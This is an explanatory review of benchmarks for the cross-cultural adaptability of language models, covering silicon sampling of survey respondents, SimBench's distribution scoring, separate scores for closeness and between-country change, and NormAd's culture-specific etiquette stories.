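# Benchmarks for the cross-cultural adaptability of language models

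## What cultural adaptability means and how it could be scored

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people around the world ask them about manners, family, food and politics. A good answer to such questions often depends on where the person lives. Cultural adaptability is the degree to which a model's answers change in the right direction, and by the right amount, when the culture changes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. A benchmark of cultural adaptability would give a model the same items for different cultures and compare the changes in its answers with the differences between people in those cultures.

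### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. Most of what a model can state about weddings in Lagos or tipping in Tokyo comes from this text. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others, often using human ratings. They can aim this stage directly at culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes one such project, CARE, which uses the preferences of native speakers of several languages as training material. The paper also argues that adding languages to a model does not by itself produce cultural competence.

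A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives a trained model. The prompt or its context may include a cue, which is information that indicates which culture is meant. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google, 2026) distinguishes explicit cues, such as the words "in Tokyo", from implicit ones, such as the language of the request or the mention of poriyal, a dish that points to a Tamil setting. It adds contextual cues, which include the earlier conversation and the location of the user's internet connection. Cues can conflict, as when someone connecting from the United States writes "flat" for an apartment. Benchmarks mostly rely on country cues, which name the country, and language cues, which are given by the language of the prompt.

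Many tests compare a model with a whole population, which requires a response distribution, the share of a group that chooses each answer to a question. Researchers can get one from a model by asking it to answer as a member of the group many times and counting the replies, or by asking it directly for the percentages. The two methods can give different results. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) tried both on the same models in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, using a loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9. For France, Mistral Small 4 rated people over 65 as 0.93 points lonelier than young adults when it answered as individual respondents, but 0.08 points less lonely when it estimated the distribution directly. Among real French respondents, the older group was one point less lonely.

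### Knowledge, alignment and adaptability

Cultural knowledge consists of the facts, customs and norms of a culture that a model can state or recognise. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) gives the example of tofu pudding, which in China is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north. A model that gets both regions right has that knowledge.

Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of a given population, whether or not the prompt names that population. Suppose 60% of adults in some country want guests to take off their shoes. A researcher asks a model 100 times whether guests should do this, without mentioning a country, and it answers yes 58 times. The model aligns closely with that country on this question, but perhaps only by luck, and the same answers would align poorly with a country where hardly anyone wants guests to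 take off their shoes.

Judging adaptability requires comparing a model's responses for at least two cultures. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. If a user from Brazil made the same request and got the same draft, the model would have adapted to neither user, even if it could recite many facts about Japanese offices. If the drafts differed in ways that people in each country would recognise as fitting, it would have adapted. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), a test of etiquette judgments, uses the word in roughly this sense. Sometimes the answer should not change between cultures, as with the boiling point of water, an example from Dev and colleagues.

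*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gives direct evidence that a model can have cultural knowledge without adapting its answers to it. The paper introduced CAPRI, a test that covers ten countries and uses conversations in English. Leading models reliably inferred the user's background from the conversation but failed to use it in their answers unless the researchers explicitly guided them to reason about it. Ten countries is a small sample, but the result is enough to rule out treating a good score on cultural facts as a sign of adaptability.

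Published work does not separate these terms so clearly. Nejadgholi and colleagues object that authors use "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably. They propose reserving "competence" for models that adjust as a conversation unfolds, a stricter requirement than adapting to a single prompt. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024) includes alignment in a broader notion of awareness. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, defines one type of alignment as predicting survey answers for particular cultures, which already involves a cultural cue. A published "alignment" score may therefore reflect adaptability or may not, and readers have to check the prompts to find out. Few studies measure several abilities side by side. Of the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE* that propose a new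 evaluation method, 94% target exactly one ability.

### What stands in for culture

Scoring cultural adaptability assumes that cultures can be told apart. The most common definition of culture in the field is loose. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "the way of life of a collective group of people", which sets the group apart from others. Liu and colleagues define it as the shared ideas, language and social practices that develop as people in a society interact. Pawar and colleagues follow the anthropologist Leslie White, who in 1959 located culture inside people, as beliefs and concepts; between them, as interaction; and outside them, in objects such as tools and art. Dev and colleagues similarly divide culture into what people think, do and make.

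These definitions largely overlap, and none of them gives a way to determine where one culture ends and the next begins. Most researchers have therefore left culture undefined. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined it. The papers used proxies for culture instead. Of these papers, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language, and 17 both.

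Country and language are practical proxies for culture. Large international surveys sample people by nationality, so researchers can cover dozens of populations with the same questions. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) explains that language carries cultural information by default, because every prompt is in some language but users often leave out their country, religion or local customs.

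Language and country are both crude stand-ins for culture. The same paper points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who live with different health systems and different beliefs about illness. A country can also contain many ways of life, so "Chinese" is too coarse a label to determine whether tofu pudding is sweet. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined 57 papers on culture and language technology, 36% of which used nationality as a stand-in for culture. It noted that many authors acknowledge that politics draws national borders and that the people inside them are not culturally uniform.

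A benchmark can use national averages as a crude proxy for culture if the claims based on it are equally modest. National averages differ on many questions, and a model that cannot reproduce those differences is unlikely to reproduce finer ones. But a good score would only show adaptation to the average resident of a country, or to whichever residents the survey reached, which is less than adaptation to a culture in any of the senses above.

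### Scoring closeness and change

Suppose a benchmark uses countries, and one of its items is a statement that people can agree or disagree with. In country A, 80% of people agree, and in country B, 30% do. Three hypothetical models each receive a country cue and predict the share of people there who agree.

| | Country A | Country B | Mean error | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
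| People | 80% | 30% | | 50 points |
| Model 1 | 55% | 55% | 25 points | 0 points |
| Model 2 | 75% | 45% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Model 3 | 95% | 65% | 25 points | 30 points |

The mean error measures alignment, or how close the predictions are to the real responses. Model 2's error is 5 points in country A and 15 in country B, for a mean of 10. When a question has only two possible answers, each error equals the total variation distance between the predicted and real response distributions. This common measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. In country A, model 1 predicts shares of 55% and 45%, and the real shares are 80% and 20%. Each share is off by 25 points, so the distance is half of 50 points, or 0.25.

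Models 1 and 3 tie on closeness, but model 1 ignores the cue, while model 3 reproduces 30 of the 50 points that separate the two countries. Model 2 also reproduces 30, because model 3's predictions are model 2's with 20 points added to each. If e<sub>A</sub> and e<sub>B</sub> are a model's errors in the two countries, counted as positive when the prediction is too high, then the error in the predicted difference between the countries is e<sub>A</sub> − e<sub>B</sub>. Any error common to both countries cancels out, so overstating agreement by the same amount in both makes a model's predictions less close but doesn't affect its adaptation. The error in the difference is −5 − 15 = −20 for model 2 and 15 − 35 = −20 for model 3.

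Checking whether the cue improves the mean error does not help either. The gain from the cue is a model's score with the cue minus its score on the same items without it. Without a cue, a model has to give one answer for both countries, and any answer between 30% and 80% has a mean error of 25 points, because its distances from the two real figures always add up to 50. If each model's answer without a cue falls in that range, the cue cuts model 2's error by 15 points and leaves model 3's unchanged, even though it separated each model's answers for the two countries by 30 points in the right direction.

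A score for adaptation also has to penalise models that exaggerate the differences between countries. A fourth model that predicted 100% for country A and 0% for country B would again have a mean error of 25 points, but it would predict twice the real difference, exaggerating it as a stereotype does. The ratio of the predicted difference to the real one measures this exaggeration. The target is 1, and a negative ratio means that the model gets the order of the countries wrong. The ratio is 0 for model 1, 0.6 for models 2 and 3, and 2 for the fourth model. Closeness and adaptation therefore need separate scores.

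Real models behave like model 3 often enough for this to matter. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared average answers across the 27 countries of the European Union. On a survey outcome labelled *Use*, Claude's averages had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones (1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly), although its answers were too low overall. The loneliness study by Li and colleagues gives an even clearer example, comparing age groups instead of countries. In France, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored young adults at 4.34 where the survey had 5.05, and older adults at 3.40 where the survey had 4.06. Both scores are about 0.7 too low, but the gap between them is almost exactly right. The score for older adults is less reliable because, in one version of the prompt, the model gave too few valid answers to meet the study's own threshold.

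Differences among many countries have two parts, how widely the countries spread out and which of them are high or low. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) scores these separately. It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each scenario was a behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. Four models estimated every society's average rating for each scenario. The spread between societies in the models' estimates was 43% to 49% of the real spread. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies, calculated for each scenario and then averaged, was only 0.23 to 0.33.

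Closeness gave a different ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error within societies, at 0.68 points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.85. On the pattern of differences, Gemini came first with 0.33 and Claude last with 0.23. Claude's last place means little because GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 and the models ran with different reasoning settings. Still, the model with clearly the smallest error was not the best at telling societies apart. The human samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. This could make the models look worse at capturing the pattern than they are, but when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students and compared its answers with those of students alone, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

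### From one model to many

In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) tested one model, GPT-3.5, on simulated people from 14 European countries and Israel. They called for work on a wider range of cultures and for a comprehensive benchmark of adaptability covering various models. Separate scores for closeness and change settle how to grade such a test, but its designers must still decide what goes into it. They must choose whether the prompt should signal a culture by naming the country or by switching language, and which nationalities and languages to cover, given that good data are easiest to find for rich countries. They must also decide whose answers count as correct, when surveys reach different people and people within a country disagree. Finally, they must work out what a difference in scores would mean if one model's training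 text was mostly English and another's included a large share of Chinese or Arabic.

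## The case for simulating real people from each country

One way to test whether a model adapts to a country is to give it the profile of someone who lives there, have it answer a questionnaire as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. Kwok and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 this way. Social scientists call the method silicon sampling when they use it to supplement or replace a survey. Researchers don't have to decide what a fitting answer for Greece or Norway would be, because Greeks and Norwegians have already answered. The human answers also show how much countries differ, so researchers can check whether the model's answers change by the right amount as well as in the right direction.

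### The experiment on populist news

The human data came from an experiment that Linda Bos and colleagues published in 2020. Participants in 14 European countries and Israel gave their demographic details and rated their relative deprivation (how vulnerable they felt politically, socially and economically). They then read a short news article in which a foundation forecast a fall in purchasing power. A quarter of them read a neutral version, and the rest read versions that blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Finally, participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two measured persuasion (how far the article had convinced them), and three measured mobilisation (how ready they were to act).

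Bos and colleagues found that blaming politicians made the article more effective, but blaming immigrants left participants less persuaded and less willing to act. They had expected blaming any outside group to make the article more effective.

Kwok and colleagues recreated all 7,286 participants as written profiles, with national groups ranging from 377 people in the Netherlands to 659 in Romania. Each prompt looked like a half-completed questionnaire, with the participant's demographic details and deprivation ratings, the version of the article they had read, and one of the five statements. GPT-3.5 supplied the missing number. The researchers chose this experiment over a survey of values partly because models tend to overgeneralise about the values of a nationality. They also wanted to test more than the model's knowledge of a culture, and the experiment recorded each person's state of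 mind before the article could affect it.

To compare the two sets of answers, they fitted the same regression to each. For persuasion, it was

P = P̄ + C<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>D</sub>D + λ<sub>E</sub>E + λ<sub>I</sub>I + λ<sub>EI</sub>EI + λ<sub>DE</sub>DE + λ<sub>DI</sub>DI + λ<sub>DEI</sub>DEI

Here P̄ is average persuasion and D is the person's deprivation rating. E is 1 if the article blamed politicians (the elite) and 0 if it did not, and I is the equivalent for immigrants. The products allow one factor to change the effect of another. The country term C<sub>i</sub> is how far country i lies above or below the average of all 15 countries after adjusting for the other terms. The regression has 15 country terms and 7 other coefficients. A second regression, for mobilisation, has the same form, so the two have 44 coefficients in total.

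The score was sign agreement, the share of coefficients that have the same sign in the human data and the simulated data. Because every estimate is uncertain, each coefficient contributes the probability that the two signs match. If p is the probability that the human coefficient is positive and q is the probability that the simulated one is, the signs match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For Austria's persuasion term, p is about 0.98, but q is about 0.51 because the simulated estimate is almost zero, so the agreement is 51%. To find out what score chance would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned GPT-3.5's answers to different profiles and calculated the score again.

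In the first of three experiments, the prompts were in English and either named the participant's country or omitted every mention of it. Without the country, sign agreement on the country terms was 51%, about chance level. Naming the country raised it to 70%, significantly above the shuffled data. Agreement on the other coefficients rose only from 62% to 64%. A good test of adaptability should show this pattern, because naming the country should help most with the differences between countries.

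In the second experiment, the researchers named the country in every prompt and repeated the whole simulation in each of 12 languages. Agreement on the country terms was good in all 12. Greek and Hebrew prompts did no better than chance on the effects of the article and of deprivation. They were the only two of the 12 languages not written in the Latin alphabet, but agreement did not generally decline with a language's distance from English.

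The third experiment matched the language to the participant, so that Poles answered in Polish and Swedes in Swedish. Agreement on the country terms then fell until it was indistinguishable from chance, even though the prompts still named the country. Assigning a random language to each country had a similar effect, but assigning one to each participant did not. The researchers write that "prompting language makes a difference, but not the correct difference". Each language shifts GPT-3.5's answers in some direction. If everyone in a country gets the same language, the shift ends up in that country's term, but if languages are mixed within countries, it averages out.

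### Right signs and wrong sizes

Noise in the human data has little effect on the 70% agreement, since a model that was certain of the right sign on every country term would score about 96%. But sign agreement ignores the size of each effect, and GPT-3.5 looks much worse on the coefficients themselves than 70% suggests. The following are some of the coefficients for persuasion, from the run in English that named the country.

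| Coefficient | People | GPT-3.5 | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative deprivation | +0.277 | +0.004 | 79% |
| Blaming politicians | +0.068 | +0.570 | 99% |
| Blaming immigrants | −0.111 | −0.749 | 100% |
| Extra effect of blaming both | −0.120 | +1.111 | 1.6% |
| Greece | +1.111 | +0.217 | 100% |
| Sweden | −0.778 | −0.041 | 92% |
| Poland | −0.483 | +0.019 | 29% |

Among people, persuasion was about 1.7 points higher at the highest deprivation rating than at the lowest. In GPT-3.5's answers the difference was 0.02 points, so the ratings had almost no effect, yet it still scored 79% on sign agreement. Its reactions to the article were about eight times as strong as people's for blame on politicians and nearly seven times as strong for blame on immigrants.

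The country terms matter most for adaptability, and GPT-3.5's answers varied too little by country. Real Swedes were 0.778 points less persuaded than the average participant, while its simulated Swedes were 0.041 points less persuaded, about a nineteenth as much. Sign agreement for Sweden was 92%.

The published coefficients are enough to calculate a better score. Across the 15 countries, the model's persuasion terms correlate at 0.66 with the human ones, but their standard deviation is only 22% as large. Without Greece, the correlation drops to 0.39. For mobilisation, the correlation is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 27% of the human one. GPT-3.5 therefore partly reproduced the pattern of which countries react more strongly, but greatly understated how much they differ. A benchmark could keep this experiment's design and report the correlation and relative standard deviation alongside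 sign agreement.

### What the personal details add

The deprivation result raises a doubt about the method. If a model's answers do not depend on what the profile says about the person, the test mainly measures what the model associates with the country.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate respondents' answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. In the main comparison, which used Qwen, country averages simulated from profiles giving only gender, age and year of birth had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real averages. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education, income and political orientation, did not consistently improve the results. Within countries, the simulated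 answers had almost no relation to the real individuals' answers. Survey noise cannot explain the gap, because two random halves of the human sample had a median correlation of 0.98 across countries.

In the same study, the model ranked the countries backwards on some questions. Most prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, and the reversals stopped when Wang explained what the two ends meant. A score based on signs would have counted those reversals as cultural errors, although the model had only misread the scale. Wang also predicted each country's average from the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model. These predictions were closer to the real averages than those from any version of the simulation, and they ranked the countries about as well. A benchmark ought to publish such a baseline, because a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to what neighbouring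 countries' survey results already predict.

Larger models with fuller profiles do not clearly avoid the problem. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models profiles of about 60 words each for World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, covering details such as religion, trust in others and general outlook. The models then had to predict each person's answers to six questions. GPT-5.4-mini was exactly right 51.0% of the time, GPT-4o 52.8% and Claude Opus 4 48.2%. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, and giving the most common answer in each country 63.2%, although this last figure is slightly inflated because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the test data.

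These failures are serious for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents. They matter less for a benchmark of cultural adaptability, which has to compare populations but doesn't need to predict what a particular Norwegian thinks. But they still weaken the case for simulating thousands of individuals, since a prompt about the whole group might be as informative.

### SimBench and its score

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) took that simpler route in *SIMBENCH*. Their benchmark describes a group to a model and asks it to predict what share of the group chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. It combines 20 existing datasets, whose participants come from more than 130 countries, and the researchers tested 45 models on it. The datasets include opinion surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings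 of jokes. The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand supply 27.9% of the data.

All SimBench questions are in English, even where the original participants answered in another language. Hu and colleagues chose this so that a low score would reflect poor simulation, not a weak grasp of the language or a bad translation. This makes models easier to compare, but the scores hold only for English prompts.

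The score builds on total variation distance (TVD). If P is the human response distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same share, then

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

A perfect prediction scores 100. A prediction as far from the human answers as an even split scores 0, and one further away scores below 0. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first option, 30% the second and 10% the third, and a model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The prediction's distance from the human answers is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. An even split's distance is (0.267 + 0.033 + 0.233)/2 = 0.267. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.267) = 62.5.

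This formula is undefined when people's answers are evenly split, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance from an even split across all items in the dataset. The same prediction can then score differently depending on the other items in the dataset. With an average distance of 0.4, the prediction in the example would score 75, and with an average of 0.2 it would score 50.

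The SimBench score measures how close a model's predictions are to real answers, but doesn't separate out how well the model adapts to each country. In the two-country example from the previous section, real agreement was 80% in country A and 30% in country B. Model 1 predicted 55% for both, and model 3 predicted 95% and 65%. If those two items made up a whole dataset, the average distance from an even split would be 25 percentage points. Model 1 would score 0 in both countries, and model 3 would score 40 in A and −40 in B. Both models would therefore average 0, although only model 3 changed its prediction with the country.

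### What SimBench found

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Extra reasoning before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, at 39.46.

Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and much worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a guess that split responses evenly across the answer options. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages models from voicing such views, even when they play a person who holds them.

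Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' scores on SimBench with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and found a correlation of 0.94. Eight models is a small sample, but such a strong correlation suggests that much of the difference in SimBench scores reflects general ability. Designers of a benchmark for cultural adaptability would need to show that it ranks models differently from a general exam.

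Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models, which had only been pretrained, with the same models after instruction tuning, a part of post-training. The effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed, which they measured by normalised entropy. This is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 tuning made the predictions worse.

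Their explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while post-training rewards it for producing preferred answers. They estimate that tuning directly adds 6.46 points, probably because the model follows the task better, but subtracts 1.74 points by narrowing its answers. However, the base and tuned models differed in how their predictions were collected as well as in their training. The base models' predictions came from the probabilities they assigned to each answer letter, whereas the tuned models had to state percentages.

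Ziaei found the same narrowing by another method. A base version of Llama 3.1 70B produced answers with 1.22 times the spread of human answers. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the spread fell to 0.59 times the human level, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Further training on World Values Survey answers produced the most accurate model in the study, which was right 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the human spread. The share was 11% for Nigeria and 70% to 87% for Western countries. Making the model's choice of words more random did not restore the spread.

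*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) also reports that all nine models it tested left out answer options on the European Social Survey that real respondents use. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that asking a model to play someone from a given country moves its average answer only part of the way towards that country's real position. A model can therefore understate both the differences between countries and the differences among people within each country. A benchmark that scores only averages would miss the error within countries.

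SimBench also tested how well models simulate narrower demographic groups, using questions from five large surveys. Models scored lower when simulating one of these groups than when simulating the general population, with average losses ranging from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at 9.91 points, followed by political groups at 4.97, and smallest for gender, at 1.24. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which these groups differ widely, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

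The weakness on religion is worrying for a cultural benchmark because many countries differ in religious practice. However, the published breakdown covers ten attributes that do not include country. SimBench spans more than 130 countries but does not report how well a model's answers change from one to another.

### Testing the differences between countries

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) scored those changes directly. Six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, answered 60 survey questions as if they were randomly chosen people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi averaged the models' predictions and examined two kinds of estimate: the share of people in one country who choose an option, and the difference in that share between two countries.

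The six models made many of the same mistakes, with 58% of the total variance in their errors common to all of them. About 65% of that common part was also the same in every country, as when the models overstate support for some policy everywhere. These errors cancel out when one country's share is subtracted from another's.

Predicted differences between countries were only modestly more accurate than predictions for single countries, with an average error of 16.6 percentage points compared with 19.9. Errors that vary from country to country remain in a difference, which contains the errors of two countries instead of one. Zerhoudi then checked which predicted differences were off by more than ten points, allowing for sampling error. The data were inconclusive for 48% of them. Of the rest, 63.7% were off by more than ten points, with each question weighted equally.

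A further test showed how a benchmark might separate a general bias from a failure to adapt. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the constant error on each question, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, but the predicted differences between them did not change, because the same amount was subtracted from each country's prediction. Correcting a model with data from some countries can therefore reduce its error in others without making it more adaptable.

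### Results for newer models

SimBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its top score does not measure what current models can do. Newer results come from other tests, and most show the same pattern as GPT-3.5's coefficients, which mostly had the right direction but often the wrong size.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, simulated participants in 15 published social science experiments with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller Qwen model. Each model correctly predicted the direction of between 78.6% and 83.3% of the effects. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. The average error in effect size was 0.80 for the Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the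 three frontier models.

Errors that large come mostly from the denominator of d, the standard deviation. A half-point difference between two groups gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but a d of 2 if simulated participants answer so alike that the standard deviation is only 0.25. In one comparison, all the simulated participants within a group gave identical answers. Training can reduce the problem. Ye and colleagues trained the Qwen model on human data that included results from 63 other experiments, and the resulting model, Chiron, got 90.5% of directions right with an average size error of 0.22. These figures show that current models still misjudge effect sizes, but they don't show how well the models adapt to a culture, because none of them measures differences between countries.

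The best country-level evidence on recent models is Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms. Even after a correction for sampling noise, which makes the real differences between societies look somewhat larger than they are, the models reproduced only 47% to 54% of the spread. That is higher than the 22% and 27% for GPT-3.5 in the news experiment, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to prove progress.

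Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that a simulation can also look better than it is when the human effect is close to zero. Researchers often count a simulated effect as a match if it falls within a fixed margin of the human one, so a model that does not react at all would pass. In an archive of 70 experiments, GPT-4's predictions matched the human result in 58 of 156 comparisons, but a constant prediction of "no effect" would also have matched in 42 of those 58.

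They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in a study from 11 countries, using the original materials in local languages. In the study, 3,361 people who believe in climate change learned how many of their compatriots agreed. This raised their intention to discuss climate change by 0.031 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the simulation, the increase was 0.040. The two results match, but a prediction of no effect would also have matched the human result.

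A related experiment in the United States was more revealing, because its message did change people's beliefs about what others think and do. People's beliefs shifted by an average of 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in Sonnet's answers. Shao and colleagues singled out this result after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Even so, the problem they describe would also affect a cultural benchmark, because a model that ignores the country cue will look accurate on a question where two countries barely differ. Test items therefore need to include large, well-measured differences, and the results should include the score a model would get by never changing its answers.

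### When simulated answers count as evidence

Researchers also disagree more broadly about what simulated participants can reveal about people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of trusting a model on questions nobody has put to people because it reproduces some known human results. They call a match in the direction and statistical significance of effects a coarse form of validation. In the largest study of this kind they discuss, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

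Two conditions would have to hold before simulated answers could simply replace human ones. The first is that the model's training text contains none of the scenarios to which researchers want to generalise. Otherwise, the model may match human answers because it has memorised them. In the news experiment, GPT-3.5 reproduced the surprising result that blaming immigrants makes the article less effective, which Kwok and colleagues call remarkable. But Bos and colleagues had published that result more than three years before the tested version of GPT-3.5 was released, so it may have been in the training text.

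The second condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to what the researchers are studying. Suppose a model overstates agreement by five points in rich countries and understates it by five in poor ones. Its average error across an equal number of each is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the two groups is wrong by ten points. High accuracy does not prevent such bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate with a bias of about 30%.

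One recommendation is to combine human and simulated answers. Researchers collect answers from a modest number of people, have a model predict those same answers, and use its errors to correct a much larger set of simulated answers. Under stated assumptions, a poor model then cannot bias the result in large samples, although it may add very little. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another project, with 100 human responses, gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulations to decide which experiments to run on people.

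Unlike the studies that Hullman and colleagues criticise, a benchmark already has the human answers and uses them to judge the model, so it does not need simulated people to be interchangeable with real ones. Their objections still limit what its scores mean. Memorised survey results would inflate the scores, and success in 15 countries would not establish success in a sixteenth. Hullman and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to define the full set of scenarios in advance and draw the test items from it at random. The average score is then a fair estimate for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some items. A cultural benchmark would therefore list the countries and questions it claims to cover and sample from that list at random, instead of using whatever data are available.

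The closest thing to a reply to Hullman and colleagues is an experiment by Hoq and Weninger (2026), *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, which cites their paper. Hoq and Weninger ask whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from simulated data as from human data under an identical analysis. 522 people in the United States had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them with a credibility label from an AI system. GPT-5.2, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B then gave ratings for the same participants and headlines.

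People rated headlines that favoured their own political side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemma, and Llama had no gap. The credibility labels moved ratings in the right direction in all three models. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in Llama's.

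Hoq and Weninger conclude that simulations can help screen hypotheses but cannot be relied on for effect sizes, which is close to Hullman and colleagues' advice. Hoq and Weninger's results for GPT-5.2 are more encouraging than their conclusion, because they show that a general-purpose model can get effect sizes nearly right without special training. But all the participants lived in the United States, so the test could not show whether GPT-5.2 would do as well on differences between countries.

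## The case for judging conduct under a stated culture

Someone invited to dinner in Cairo might ask a chatbot whether to finish everything on the plate. She needs to know which norm applies at that table and what it means for her. An estimate of how many Egyptians hold each opinion about hospitality would not help her much. On this view, a model adapts to a culture when it applies that culture's norms to a particular situation. A benchmark would then describe what somebody did, state the culture, and have the model judge whether the behaviour was acceptable there.

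Rao and colleagues built NormAd on this idea. They argue that direct questions about customs, such as whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India, test only a model's knowledge of them. People who move between cultures also have to adjust their behaviour to the situation, which Molinsky called cultural code-switching in 2007. Judging conduct is also simpler to score than simulating a population, because each story has one correct answer and researchers don't need a response distribution. However, a single correct answer cannot show how many people in the country would mind the conduct.

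### One story at three levels of context

In one NormAd story, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house. He eagerly eats everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to decide whether this was acceptable, and can answer yes, no or neither. The story does not mention a country. That information comes in a separate line of the prompt, which has three versions.

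The most explicit version includes the rule of thumb that it is correct to leave a little food on the plate, to signify abundance and show appreciation. Michael left none, so the answer is no. Another version includes the country, Egypt, and the general value of respecting and appreciating the host's effort. The value alone could mislead a model, because Michael meant to show appreciation. The model has to supply the fact that guests in Egypt do so by leaving food. The last version includes only the country, so the model has to infer that the norm about leftovers is the relevant one.

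NormAd has 2,633 such stories from 75 countries. In 943 of them, the character follows the local norm, so the correct answer is "yes". In 875, the character breaks it, so the answer is "no". In the other 815, which are neutral, the rule has no bearing on what the character does, so the answer is "neither". In a neutral story for Mexico, the rule is that guests may compliment the food whatever they think of it, but the story is about Alex sharing a meal with a friend who turns up unexpectedly.

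### How the stories came about

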